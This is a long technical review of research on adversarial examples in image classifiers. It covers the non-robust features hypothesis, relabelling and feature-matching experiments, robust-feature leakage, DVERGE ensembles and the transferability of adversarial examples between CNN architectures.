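| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a selection of photographs from the large ImageNet collection, sorted into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Ilyas and colleagues used an L2 budget of 3 for this dataset.

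The nine groups are very unequal in size, because 118 of their 203 ImageNet classes are dogs. If the test images have the same proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time. Training on either relabelled set wouldn't produce such a network, because random targets make all nine labels about equally common and the shift makes a different label the most common. Still, CIFAR-10 results are easier to compare with chance because its classes are equal in size.

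The drop from 63.3% to 43.7% does not isolate the harm done by misleading visible content, because Ilyas and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each set. On CIFAR-10, they used a learning rate of 0.01 with data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) for the random-target set, and a rate of 0.1 without augmentation for the shifted-target set.

Distill, the online journal that published comments on the paper and the replies, warned that findings about adversarial examples often fail to replicate because even careful researchers can accidentally use a weak attack. This is less of a problem for the relabelling experiments than for claims about robustness. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, but in these experiments it would probably just make the perturbations less informative and lower the new network's accuracy.

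Park, Wei and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), using ResNet-18, a smaller network, and ten groups of ImageNet classes. Their best network classified 74.5% of the ordinary test images correctly. This extends the result to another network and dataset, though it is not a fully independent replication because Mądry worked on both papers.

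### Changing the source model and the test labels

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction with a robust source model, adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 0.5. Perturbations of that size often don't change a robust model's predicted label, so they should add few strongly predictive patterns.

They also scored the shifted-target networks against shifted test labels, without changing the test photographs, so "frog" counted as the right answer for a dog. In the Reddit discussion after the paper's release, its first author, writing as andrew_ilyas, explained that non-robust features help a network predict the true labels and hurt it on the shifted ones, while robust features do the opposite.

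| Source model | Random-target network, true labels | Shifted-target network, true labels | Shifted-target network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With the robust source model, the shifted-target network mostly learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, and it scored below chance. If a flaw in the procedure had leaked the true labels, this network should have benefited too. The success of the other shifted-target network therefore depends on what the standard model's perturbations contain.

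Visible content did have some influence on that network. It misclassified 56.3% of the test photographs. It assigned 16.2% of all test photographs to the shifted class, compared with about 6% if its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

The 25.2% in the random-target column is harder to interpret. It is well above chance even though the source model was robust. Some of it may come from non-robust features that the source model still uses, since that model loses accuracy under attack. But leakage would also produce an above-chance score on the random-target set and no benefit on the shifted-target set.

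Researchers cannot tune these networks on held-out images from the relabelled set, as they usually would, because those images have the new labels too, and accuracy on them does not predict accuracy on ordinary photographs. For the sets made with a robust model, test accuracy declined as training went on, and Ilyas and colleagues reported the final value instead of the best one.

They may have fitted their training settings to the CIFAR-10 test set. To check for this, they also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that Recht and colleagues assembled for the same ten classes. The random-target network scored 55% and the shifted-target network 44%. Both scores were higher than the usual relation between accuracy on the two test sets would predict, so overfitting to the original test set is unlikely to explain the networks' accuracy.

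### How much could leaked robust features explain?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for leakage by training classifiers on robust features alone. The features came from a robust linear model trained on CIFAR-10. This model computes one weighted sum of pixels for each of the ten classes, and because these sums are linear, Goh could calculate their robustness exactly.

Goh checked robustness to perturbations of L2 length up to 0.25. Each feature had to keep a non-negative correlation with the label for at least one class, whatever the perturbation. The linear model had to keep the same prediction on at least 80% of the test images. Goh then trained a linear classifier on these ten features, once on each relabelled set, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

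The classifier scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set, so leaked robust features can account for some of the random-target result. It scored 6.81% after training on the shifted-target set, which is worse than chance, as one would expect if it had learned to associate the leaked features with the wrong labels. Goh advised caution about the random-target result but found it plausible that non-robust features drive most of the shifted-target accuracy.

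Goh gives the 23.5% as a share of 88%, but the random-target accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. A later correction to the paper probably doesn't explain the mismatch, since a reader in the Reddit discussion had also quoted 63.3%. Goh most likely read the Restricted ImageNet column by mistake, where the corresponding figure is 87.9%. Goh's 44% for the shifted-target set does match the CIFAR-10 result.

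Leakage looks more important when measured against the correct total. Robust linear features recover 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance, or about a quarter. If the total were 88%, they would recover only about a sixth.

Even the corrected share is a rough guide. Goh points out that non-linear robust features might recover more. On the other hand, the test measures what a classifier can learn from these features, and the ResNet-50 may not have learned the same thing. Goh also certified the features against perturbations of length 0.25, but the perturbations in the relabelled sets could be as long as 0.5. Some of the features may be non-robust at that length, and if so, their contribution would not count as leakage by the original experiment's standard.

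Engstrom and colleagues replied that leakage was a valid concern and one of their main reasons for building the shifted-target set. They rely on that set for the claim that non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs. They still use the random-target result to support a more modest claim, that PGD alters features of the data and that a model can learn from images that look mislabelled to a person.

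That reply is convincing. Goh tested only linear features, so a more complicated form of leakage is still possible, but it would have to outweigh visible content that consistently points to the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3%.

Park and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on leakage, using universal perturbations, each of which pushes many different images towards the same target class. When magnified, these perturbations contain recognisable parts of the target class, such as the heads of cats and dogs or the outlines of cars, whereas ordinary perturbations still look meaningless. A network trained on universal perturbations reached only 23.2%, compared with 74.5% for ordinary ones. If the new networks learned mainly from faint traces of things a person would recognise, the universal perturbations should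 have been the better training material.

The comparison is flawed because a universal perturbation repeats across images. A network might learn to spot the repeated pattern without learning anything that helps with ordinary photographs. Accuracy had already fallen to 57.1% when each perturbation had to work on two images at once, and was 19.1% with 256. The experiment is evidence against a simple version of the leakage explanation but doesn't rule leakage out.

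### Matching a model's internal features

Ilyas and colleagues built two more training sets by a different method. In each set, they wanted the features used by a chosen model to remain as predictive of the label as before, and all other features to be useless for predicting it. They treated the activations of a model's penultimate layer as its features.

Let g(x) be the list of these activations for image x. To convert a photograph of a dog, they started from another training image chosen at random, perhaps a truck, and changed its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

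‖ g(x_r) − g(x) ‖₂

where x is the dog and x_r is the changing image. After 1,000 steps, x_r produces activations close to the dog's, and it goes into the new training set with the label "dog". There is no perturbation budget, and the only limit is that the pixel values must stay valid.

Because the starting image is chosen at random, features other than the perturbation do not predict the label. An image labelled "dog" is as likely to have started as a truck as any other picture, so the remaining truck features are uninformative. This works only if the optimisation does not alter features it isn't targeting, which Ilyas and colleagues assumed but could not guarantee.

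They made one dataset with a robust model's activations (D_R) and another with a standard model's (D_NR). They also made a version of each by starting from random noise and taking 10,000 steps. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set and under L2 attack. All the networks in the table received standard training except the adversarially trained model.

| Training data | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
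|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| D_R, started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| D_R, started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| D_NR, started from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| D_NR, started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Standard training on D_R produced a fairly robust network. Weak attacks can make a model look robust, so Ilyas and colleagues also tested the network with PGD using up to 2,500 steps and with an attack that used a different loss function. Neither reduced its accuracy by more than two percentage points.

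The network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained model. At ε = 0.25, it scored 77.33% under attack on its training images and 62.49% on unseen images converted the same way, but about 48% on ordinary test photographs. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from imperfect generalisation, and part from differences between converted images and real ones.

Engstrom and colleagues use D_R to argue against theories that vulnerability comes from a standard ingredient of training, such as the ResNet architecture, stochastic gradient descent or batch normalisation (a method of rescaling activations during training). The network trained on D_R used all three and still became partly robust, so none of them makes a network fully vulnerable on every dataset. But D_R cannot replace adversarial training, because creating it required an adversarially trained model.

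The D_NR images tend to look more like their starting image than like the image they encode, so the altered truck still looks like a truck but is labelled "dog". A network trained on these images nevertheless classified 87.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. This is higher than the accuracy from either relabelled set, but it is weaker evidence about non-robust features. The method has no perturbation budget, so it can change robust features too, and a standard model's activations presumably reflect some robust features as well.

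Starting from noise cut the D_NR network's accuracy almost in half. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happened because the images had become too unlike real photographs. The same change barely lowered the D_R network's accuracy, and the D_R images that started from noise still resembled the originals.

### Patterns in photographs or quirks of the source model?

Suppose the source model was vulnerable only because of a bug. It might give a large weight to some pixel pattern that happened to match the labels in its training images but has no relation to the labels of new photographs. PGD would add or subtract this pattern to reach each target class, so the pattern would predict the new labels very well. The new network would learn to rely on it and would then fail on ordinary photographs.

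Engstrom and colleagues argue on this basis that bugs alone cannot explain the results. The argument is good for standard networks under PGD, though whether the new network learns about the data or merely imitates the source model is a separate dispute. The perturbations in some images could still be bugs, because a network could learn useful patterns from a set in which only some of the perturbations contained them. The 43.7% therefore does not measure how common perturbations with useful patterns are.

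The results also don't establish how much standard models depend on non-robust features when they learn from ordinary photographs. In the Reddit discussion, one reader argued that robust features matter more. A network trained on the random-target set scores 63.3%, so restoring the robust features would add about 30 percentage points, while adding non-robust features to robust ones gains only 5 to 15 points.

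andrew_ilyas replied that such comparisons depend on the perturbation budget, because a robust model trained to withstand larger but still imperceptible changes does much worse. He also pointed to the shifted-target network, which could use either kind of feature and did better on the true labels than on the shifted ones. He argued only that nobody could conclude that robust features are always more important, and did not claim that non-robust ones are.

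However, networks may rely on non-robust features less when trained on unaltered data than results from the shifted-target set suggest. PGD takes 100 steps on each image to raise the source model's confidence in the target class as far as it can, so the non-robust features in a perturbed image may be stronger and more consistent than those in an ordinary photograph.

The balance should also depend on the perturbation budget, ε. A conference reviewer of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues asked how sensitive the shifted-target result is to ε, and the paper reports only one budget for each dataset. With a very small budget, PGD could reverse few features, and the new network would presumably learn the visible content. If the budget were very large, PGD could also reverse features that people use, so success on the test set would no longer show that imperceptible patterns are predictive.

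## Do models that pick up the same brittle features share adversarial examples?

The relabelling experiments found patterns in perturbations that help a new model classify ordinary photographs, but they don't prove that the same patterns make adversarial examples transfer. Two experiments test that link more directly. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that those that learned most from one model's perturbations were also fooled most often by its adversarial examples. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained models to avoid each other's non-robust features, and adversarial examples then seldom transferred between them. Both results fit the hypothesis, although other explanations could account for part of each.

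### Five architectures and one source model

Ilyas and colleagues trained VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 on the shifted-target set, whose labels match perturbations made on a standard ResNet-50 rather than the visible picture. They then measured each network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs. To find each architecture's transfer rate, they also trained standard models of all five on the original data and counted how often adversarial examples computed on the source ResNet-50 fooled them.

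The transfer rates rise with the accuracies. The accuracies range from about 25% to 50% and the transfer rates from about 60% to 100%, with VGG-16 lowest on both and ResNet-50 highest.

The accuracies come from networks that learned from the perturbations, while the transfer rates come from attacks on separate networks trained only on ordinary photographs. The two groups have only their architectures in common, which suggests that an architecture tends to learn certain patterns, and that some architectures tend to learn patterns closer to ResNet-50's than others do.

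At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting a success only when the second model gave the attacker's chosen label. The architectures that learned most from the perturbations were again the easiest to fool. This version is more informative because a model that is simply fragile might misclassify many perturbed images, but there is no particular reason its errors would match the label the attacker chose for a different network.

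Tramèr and colleagues found many perpendicular directions that fooled two models at once. Ilyas and colleagues also suggest that these directions correspond to non-robust features that both models use in a similar way.

### What else could line up the five points?

Five points are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Even if five independent architectures showed a correlation of 0.95, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.42 to 0.997. These five aren't independent either, since one has the same architecture as the source and another is a smaller version of it, and excluding these two ResNets would leave only three points.

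Similarity between the source and target models is therefore a confound. The hypothesis predicts that similar architectures will share adversarial examples, but similar networks might also respond alike to strange inputs for reasons unrelated to predictive patterns. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) measured transfer across 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet models and suggested that most recent networks might have peculiarities that confine their adversarial examples to the same family.

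Transfer can be asymmetric. In the same work, adversarial examples made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 did not transfer very well to VGG. Shared features can also produce this asymmetry. Suppose model A averages 100 weak coordinates, as in the earlier worked example, and model C averages 400, including all of A's. An attack that shifts all 400 against the label cuts A's accuracy to 2.3%, but an attack on only A's 100 leaves C 97.7% accurate. The ranking of target models may therefore be quite different for different source models, and the five-architecture comparison used only ResNet-50 as a source.

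Another possible cause is that some architectures are easier to train and better at picking up faint patterns of any kind. They would learn more from perturbations made with any source model, and their standard versions would rely more on faint patterns and be easier to fool. The five points would then line up even if no architecture had a particular tendency to learn the same features as ResNet-50. Repeating the experiment with VGG-16 as the source would help distinguish the two explanations. VGG networks should move from the bottom of the ranking to the top if specific shared features matter, but the order should change little if the cause is a general ability to pick up faint patterns.

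The two scores also measure different things. The shifted-target set tests whether an architecture can learn ResNet-50's patterns when nothing else helps on ordinary photographs. The transfer rate depends on whether a standard model uses those patterns when it can also use the visible content. An architecture could be able to learn a pattern and still make little use of it. The two scores were correlated across architectures anyway, which is some evidence for the hypothesis, but a correlation can't show what would happen if someone changed the features that a model uses.

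### Training models to use different features

Yang and colleagues attempted that change by training an ensemble, a group of models whose average output serves as the prediction, so that each member would have different weaknesses. They hoped that if an attack fooled one member, the others could still outvote that member.

The method first isolates a member's non-robust features. Take two members, A and B, a photograph of a ship and a photograph of a dog. The trainer looks for an image z that solves

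minimise over z of ‖ A_l(z) − A_l(dog) ‖₂², with every pixel of z within ε of the ship photograph

where A_l is the output of layer l in model A. The result still looks like a ship, but model A's activations resemble those it has for the dog. This is the method behind the feature-matched sets, except that Yang and colleagues added a perturbation budget and drew the layer at random for each pass through the data.

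Image z was made without model B, so if B also labels it "dog", B responds to the same imperceptible patterns as A. Yang and colleagues define the diversity of two models as their average loss when each classifies the images made from the other, with "dog" as the target label, so a high loss means that the patterns they respond to overlap little.

Training could try to maximise this loss directly, but the loss has no upper limit and training might diverge. They therefore trained B to give the label of the visible picture:

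minimise over B the average of L(B, z, "ship"), summed over the z made from every other member

The members all start as ordinary trained models, then take turns learning to avoid the others' current weaknesses. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, they were ResNet-20s, small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Ordinary ResNet-20s overlap heavily by this measure. Yang and colleagues made such images from one standard model and gave them to another. The second model's average loss on the visible label was 1.73 with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and 4.74 with a budget of 0.07. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 18% and 0.9% for that label.

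In a three-model ensemble trained with DVERGE, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one model also fooled another. The attack was untargeted PGD with 50 steps, five random starts and an L-infinity budget of 0.03. Far more examples transferred on the same test with two earlier methods for diversifying ensembles. With ADP, which makes the models' lower-ranked predictions differ, 60% to 70% transferred. With GAL, which makes the models' loss gradients point in different directions, more than 80% transferred between two of the three models.

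*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* helps explain GAL's failure. It found that different models' gradients were already perpendicular to each other while their decision boundaries aligned well, so gradients at a single point are evidently a poor guide to whether two models share a weakness.

The next table compares ensembles of three models. For the last column, Yang and colleagues made 30 adversarial versions of each image using separate standard ensembles, and counted the image as correct only if the tested ensemble classified all 30 correctly.

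| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under direct attack, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy on transferred examples, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 9.3% | 39.8% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 37.4% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 69.1% | 73.2% |

### How much does DVERGE prove?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the DVERGE objective amounts to training each member of the ensemble on adversarial examples made for the others. Low transfer between members is therefore close to what they trained for, and it would be expected even if adversarial examples did not exploit predictive patterns. The ensemble's accuracy is more interesting. If its members had learned to ignore fragile patterns, they should have resembled adversarially trained networks of the same size, whose ensemble reached only 77.2% on ordinary photographs.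 The DVERGE ensemble reached 91.3%, but its accuracy fell to 2.2% under direct attack at a budget of 0.03. One would expect these results if the members still use non-robust features but no longer share the same ones.

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training supports the same conclusion. In an eight-member ensemble, it raised ordinary accuracy from 79.4% to 85.0% and lowered accuracy under direct attacks of size 0.03 from 48.9% to 40.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute this tradeoff to extra non-robust features, which help on ordinary photographs and hurt under attack. However, adversarial training alone used attacks on the whole ensemble, while the combination used attacks on each member, so the two training runs differed in more than the addition of DVERGE.

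Some of the drop in transfer may come from the individual members being more robust. When Yang and colleagues matched only early layers, each member became noticeably harder to attack directly. Matching only late layers gave lower transfer and less individual robustness. Choosing layers at random produces some of both effects, so the 3% to 6% can't all be evidence of separate features.

In an ensemble of five trained with a budget of 0.07, 79% of the adversarial examples made on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% transferred in the other direction, although few transferred between most other pairs. Yang and colleagues did not explain this. The data may not contain enough distinct non-robust features for five small networks to each rely on different ones, or the result may come from a quirk of the optimisation.

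DVERGE ensembles seem to share features with one another. The three-member ensemble's accuracy on transferred examples dropped from 51.0% to 23.8% when the surrogates were separately trained DVERGE ensembles. An attack on a whole DVERGE ensemble has to overcome several sets of features at once, and those sets apparently recur in other ensembles trained this way. The surrogates' partial robustness might also have made their examples transfer better.

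A sharper test would combine this method with relabelling. An experimenter could perturb and relabel photographs using one DVERGE member at a time, train new networks on each set, and test whether the networks from every set classify ordinary photographs better than chance. If they did, that would show that the members had separated by learning different predictive patterns and not just different quirks.

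### Same mistake, different mistake or no mistake

Both experiments mostly treat transfer as yes or no, but a second model can fail in more than one way. Suppose an adversarial example makes the first model classify a cat as a dog. The second model may also label it "dog", label it "frog", or still label it "cat". If the perturbation works by adding dog patterns that both models detect, it is unclear why the second model would choose "frog".

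*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) had already distinguished transfer in which both models give the same wrong label from transfer in which the second model may give any wrong label. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, made the difference their subject. They used the same strict count of transfer as Tramèr and colleagues and sorted the target model's answers into three groups:

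- Unfooled: the target model gives the true label.
- Same mistake: it gives the surrogate's wrong label.
- Different mistake: it gives some other wrong label.

The experiments used three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs). The attacks were a one-step gradient attack and ten-step PGD, both targeted and untargeted, with L2 budgets of 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5.0 for STL-10. Some target models were closely related to the surrogate, such as a network with the same architecture and starting weights, or an earlier checkpoint from the surrogate's training.

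Same mistakes made up most of the errors, so their rate was bound to correlate with the overall transfer rate. Across target models, that correlation was above 0.99. Same mistakes were also more common when the two models' decision boundaries were closer together, and the correlation between their rate and the distance was stronger than −0.90 in every case.

A test on photographs of aircraft gives better evidence that perturbations carry patterns of a specific class. It had 100 classes, so a target model that chose its wrong answers at random would match the surrogate in about 1% of its errors. With targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 surrogate, between 6.0% and 9.8% of VGG-16's errors matched the surrogate's, depending on the attack. Untargeted attacks produced the same mistakes much more often. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports in its supplement that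 when the two models' wrong answers differed after an untargeted one-step attack, they often named aircraft from the same manufacturer. The target model may have recognised roughly the right pattern and assigned it to a neighbouring class.

Yet even nearly identical models sometimes made different mistakes. On STL-10, about 20% of the examples from a targeted one-step attack caused a different mistake in a network with the same architecture and starting weights as the surrogate. A model and its earlier checkpoints also made different mistakes. Larger perturbations caused more shared mistakes, but the rate of different mistakes stayed level or rose. If different mistakes happened only because the perturbations were too weak to move the second model to the intended class, larger perturbations should have reduced them.

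### One perturbation, two classes

Waseda and colleagues suggest that an adversarial example can contain non-robust features of several classes at once, so two models that use the same features may still make different mistakes if they weight them differently. For example, a perturbed image of a cat might contain both dog and frog patterns. A model that gives more weight to the dog patterns would classify it as a dog, while one that gives more weight to the frog patterns would classify it as a frog.

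To test this, they made perturbations that pushed two models towards different classes. For each image they drew two target classes at random, y₁ for model F₁ and y₂ for model F₂, and used PGD to

minimise over x′ within the budget of L(F₁, x′, y₁) + L(F₂, x′, y₂)

On CIFAR-10, a single perturbation made a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 each give the answer chosen for it in 95.4% of cases. This worked in 92.0% of cases even for two ResNet-18s that started from identical weights.

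They then relabelled the whole set in two ways, once with y₁ and once with y₂, and trained new networks on each version. If the perturbations contained useful patterns of both classes, both versions should teach a network something about ordinary photographs. These are the accuracies on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set:

| Models under attack | Labels used | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
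| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's target class | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's target class | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | First model's target class | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Second model's target class | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | First model's target class | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| Two VGG-16s | Second model's target class | 11.0% | 73.1% |

Most of these scores are far above the 10% expected from guessing. The targets were random, so leaked robust features could have contributed, but these scores are more than twice what Goh's linear classifier got from leakage. The perturbations evidently contained predictive patterns for both chosen classes.

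The two exceptions, 10.2% and 11.0%, probably reflect unsuccessful training rather than patterns that a ResNet-18 can't learn, since another ResNet-18 reached 63.5% on perturbations made against VGG-16s. Waseda and colleagues count 10.2% as above chance, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points on 10,000 test images is too small to distinguish from chance.

In the same results, VGG-16 learned from perturbations made against ResNet-18s about as well as a new ResNet-18 did, and slightly better in two of three cases. In Ilyas and colleagues' comparison of five architectures, VGG-16 had learned least from ResNet-50's perturbations. The experiments differ in the source model, the choice of targets and the training settings, and some of the VGG-16s trained on ResNet-18 perturbations used batch normalisation. Still, the ranking does not appear to be stable, and the original five data points can't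 establish which architectures share the most features with ResNets.

The two-target experiment shows that an attacker with access to both models can put patterns of two classes into one perturbation, but the different mistakes that needed explaining arose when the attacker had only the surrogate. A closer test would collect the examples that caused those mistakes, relabel them with the second model's unexpected answer, and train a new network on them. If the network learned anything useful, frog patterns must have entered the perturbation while the attacker was aiming for "dog".

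### Equal features, unequal weights

A calculation in the supplement makes the point about weights exact. It uses the weak coordinates from the earlier worked example, but with d of them, each with a mean of ηy instead of 0.2y. Model A gives them the weights 1, 2, 3 and so on up to d, and model B gives them the same weights in reverse order. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.11, each model is about 99.9% accurate.

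Shifting the first 500 coordinates, which B weights most heavily, by 2η against the label reduces B's accuracy to about 7%, while A's stays at about 93%. The perturbation barely transfers even though the two models use exactly the same features, all of them non-robust.

However, the result depends on a perturbation that Waseda and colleagues chose by hand. An L-infinity attacker on B would shift all 1,000 coordinates, because every weight is positive, and would reverse both models completely. An L2 attacker on B would shift each coordinate in proportion to B's weight for it. A shift just large enough to reverse B's average score, taking its accuracy to 0.1%, would bring A's average score to zero and its accuracy to 50%. Unequal weights therefore reduce transfer under a standard L2 attack, but by much less than the calculation suggests, and they don't reduce it at all here under an L-infinity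 attack.

### Does this make the hypothesis harder to refute?

Ilyas and colleagues had already included the condition that models use their shared features similarly, so Waseda and colleagues' account extends the original argument rather than contradicting it. It also explains how a single perturbation can lead two similar models to different wrong answers without any bug, which the simpler version did not explain.

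At present, the extension loosens the hypothesis more than it refines it. The hypothesis was already compatible with almost any transfer rate, and now it also fits any mixture of same and different mistakes, unless someone measures the weights independently.

Waseda and colleagues predicted that a perturbation computed on several models at once would contain mainly the features those models share, so same mistakes would increase and different mistakes would decrease. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using ResNet-18 alone, and then ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together, with VGG-16 as the target model. The percentages below are shares of the examples that fooled ResNet-18.

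| VGG-16's answer | Made on ResNet-18 | Made on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3,910 (85.3%) | 1,954 (64.9%) |
| Same mistake | 426 (9.3%) | 842 (28.0%) |
| Different mistake | 250 (5.5%) | 216 (7.2%) |
| All examples that fooled ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 3,012 |

Same mistakes rose sharply, as predicted. Waseda and colleagues also report that different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, but fewer examples fooled the surrogate, ResNet-18, in the second attack. As a share of those examples, which is how they define the rate, different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. They fell from 37% to 20% as a share of VGG-16's errors, so whether the predicted fall occurred depends on the denominator.

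The half that clearly succeeded doesn't distinguish the hypothesis from other explanations either. Researchers had known since 2016 that attacking several models together helps a chosen label transfer, and similar decision boundaries would also explain this. Waseda and colleagues do not conclude that non-robust features cause all the mistakes of either kind.

### Measuring overlap without counting mistakes

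Looking inside the second model can make the claim about shared features more testable. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) examines how far a targeted adversarial example carries over the activations of a network's representation layer, the internal layer that summarises the image before the final decision. The paper's term for this is representation transferability, which differs from the usual measure of whether the output changes.

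An attack could transfer between two networks through either of two kinds of overlap. The networks might share only a few especially vulnerable features, enough to change the prediction, while the rest of their representations are unrelated. Or they might share many features, so that a perturbation made to resemble a dog in one network would resemble a dog throughout the other's representation. Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing the networks' activations, but not from the transfer rate alone.

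The results suggest that overlap between standard networks is uneven. No standard network had features that overlapped substantially with those of all the others, whereas the features of slightly robust surrogates overlapped with those of many networks. This fits the pattern of transfer among ImageNet models, which is asymmetric and largely confined to model families, better than the idea that all standard networks share one set of non-robust features. The measurement starts from adversarial examples, so it can show that two networks respond alike but not that the shared response helps to classify new photographs.

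*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) measures how useful non-robust features are separately from how well adversarial examples transfer. It compares models trained with different objectives, including ordinary classification and methods that learn from images without labels. It finds that non-robust features useful under one objective are of little use under another, and that adversarial examples transfer poorly between models trained with different objectives. Together, these results support the link between shared features and transfer. However, the features' limited usefulness counts against the broader claim that they belong to the data regardless of the training objective.

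## What about adversarial examples that do not transfer?

An attacker can deliberately make adversarial examples that do not transfer, for almost any image. Nakkiran altered the standard attack so that it fooled one CIFAR-10 classifier while ten similar classifiers stayed correct, and the resulting examples almost never transferred to a freshly trained network. New networks trained on these examples also learned almost nothing about ordinary photographs. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs, but the result fits the hypothesis, which predicts that transfer and learnable content should disappear together.

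### Steering the attack away from shared features

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so following the gradient probably makes the picture slightly bluer. That part of the change is related to planes, and other models may respond to it too. Nakkiran suggested that the rest of the gradient, which PGD follows at the same time, points in more or less random directions that matter only to the attacked network.

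To isolate the second part, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. For an image with true class y and target class t, the attack on network f takes PGD steps to

minimise over x′ within the budget of L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term is the ordinary targeted attack loss. The second stays low as long as the ten other networks predict the true label. If a step makes the picture bluer and shifts those networks' predictions towards "plane", the second term grows and later steps undo the change. The resulting perturbation changes f's prediction without changing those of the other networks.

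Nakkiran ran ten steps of each attack, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 2.5, then tested the examples on a ResNet-18 that had not been used to make them. An example counted as transferring only if this model assigned it to the attacker's chosen class.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% |
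| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

A transfer rate of 0.8% is close to the rate expected without an attack, so ten networks were evidently an adequate substitute for an eleventh. A network that misclassifies 5% of ordinary images, with its errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes, predicts any particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time.

All of these networks had the same architecture. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also suppressed transfer between different architectures, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its most precise method needed the parameters of the models that the examples were not supposed to fool.

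### What a new network learns from them

Nakkiran next repeated the shifted-target experiment, in which every perturbed image is labeled as the class after its own. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs, first against the true labels and then against the shifted ones.

| Perturbations in the training set | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
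| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the perturbations that do not transfer, the network matched the visible content to the wrong names, as a person would have done.

The PGD rows are also an independent replication of the original result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Nakkiran was sceptical at first but found the effect easy to reproduce under many settings. In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues stress that networks trained on the shifted-target set follow the non-robust features more than the visible content. That was true of their own network and of Nakkiran's L2 run, but in his L-infinity run the network followed the visible content more, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

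The 2.5% and 2.8% figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a network can fit this set using the visible content and ignore a faint useful pattern in the perturbations. Nakkiran's second term may even strengthen patterns of the true class, which the new network would then learn to associate with the wrong label.

A random-target set avoids both problems, because its labels are unrelated to the true classes. Crawford and colleagues built one with Nakkiran's attack, and the network trained on it scored 11.3% on ordinary photographs, barely above chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. The perturbations from Nakkiran's attack therefore contained almost no information about the target class that carried over to real images. With shifted targets, the scores were 7.8% for Nakkiran's attack and 33.4% for PGD.

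### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran's other experiment used data with no fragile patterns. Each image was the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and either all white (+1 at every pixel) or all black (−1 at every pixel). Random noise then moved each pixel by up to 0.1, and a random 10% of the images had the wrong label. Only brightness predicts the label, and a linear classifier that uses it can withstand any L-infinity perturbation up to 0.9. Nakkiran had dismissed the original definition of a non-robust feature as vacuous, and argued that this problem has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the geometry of the data.

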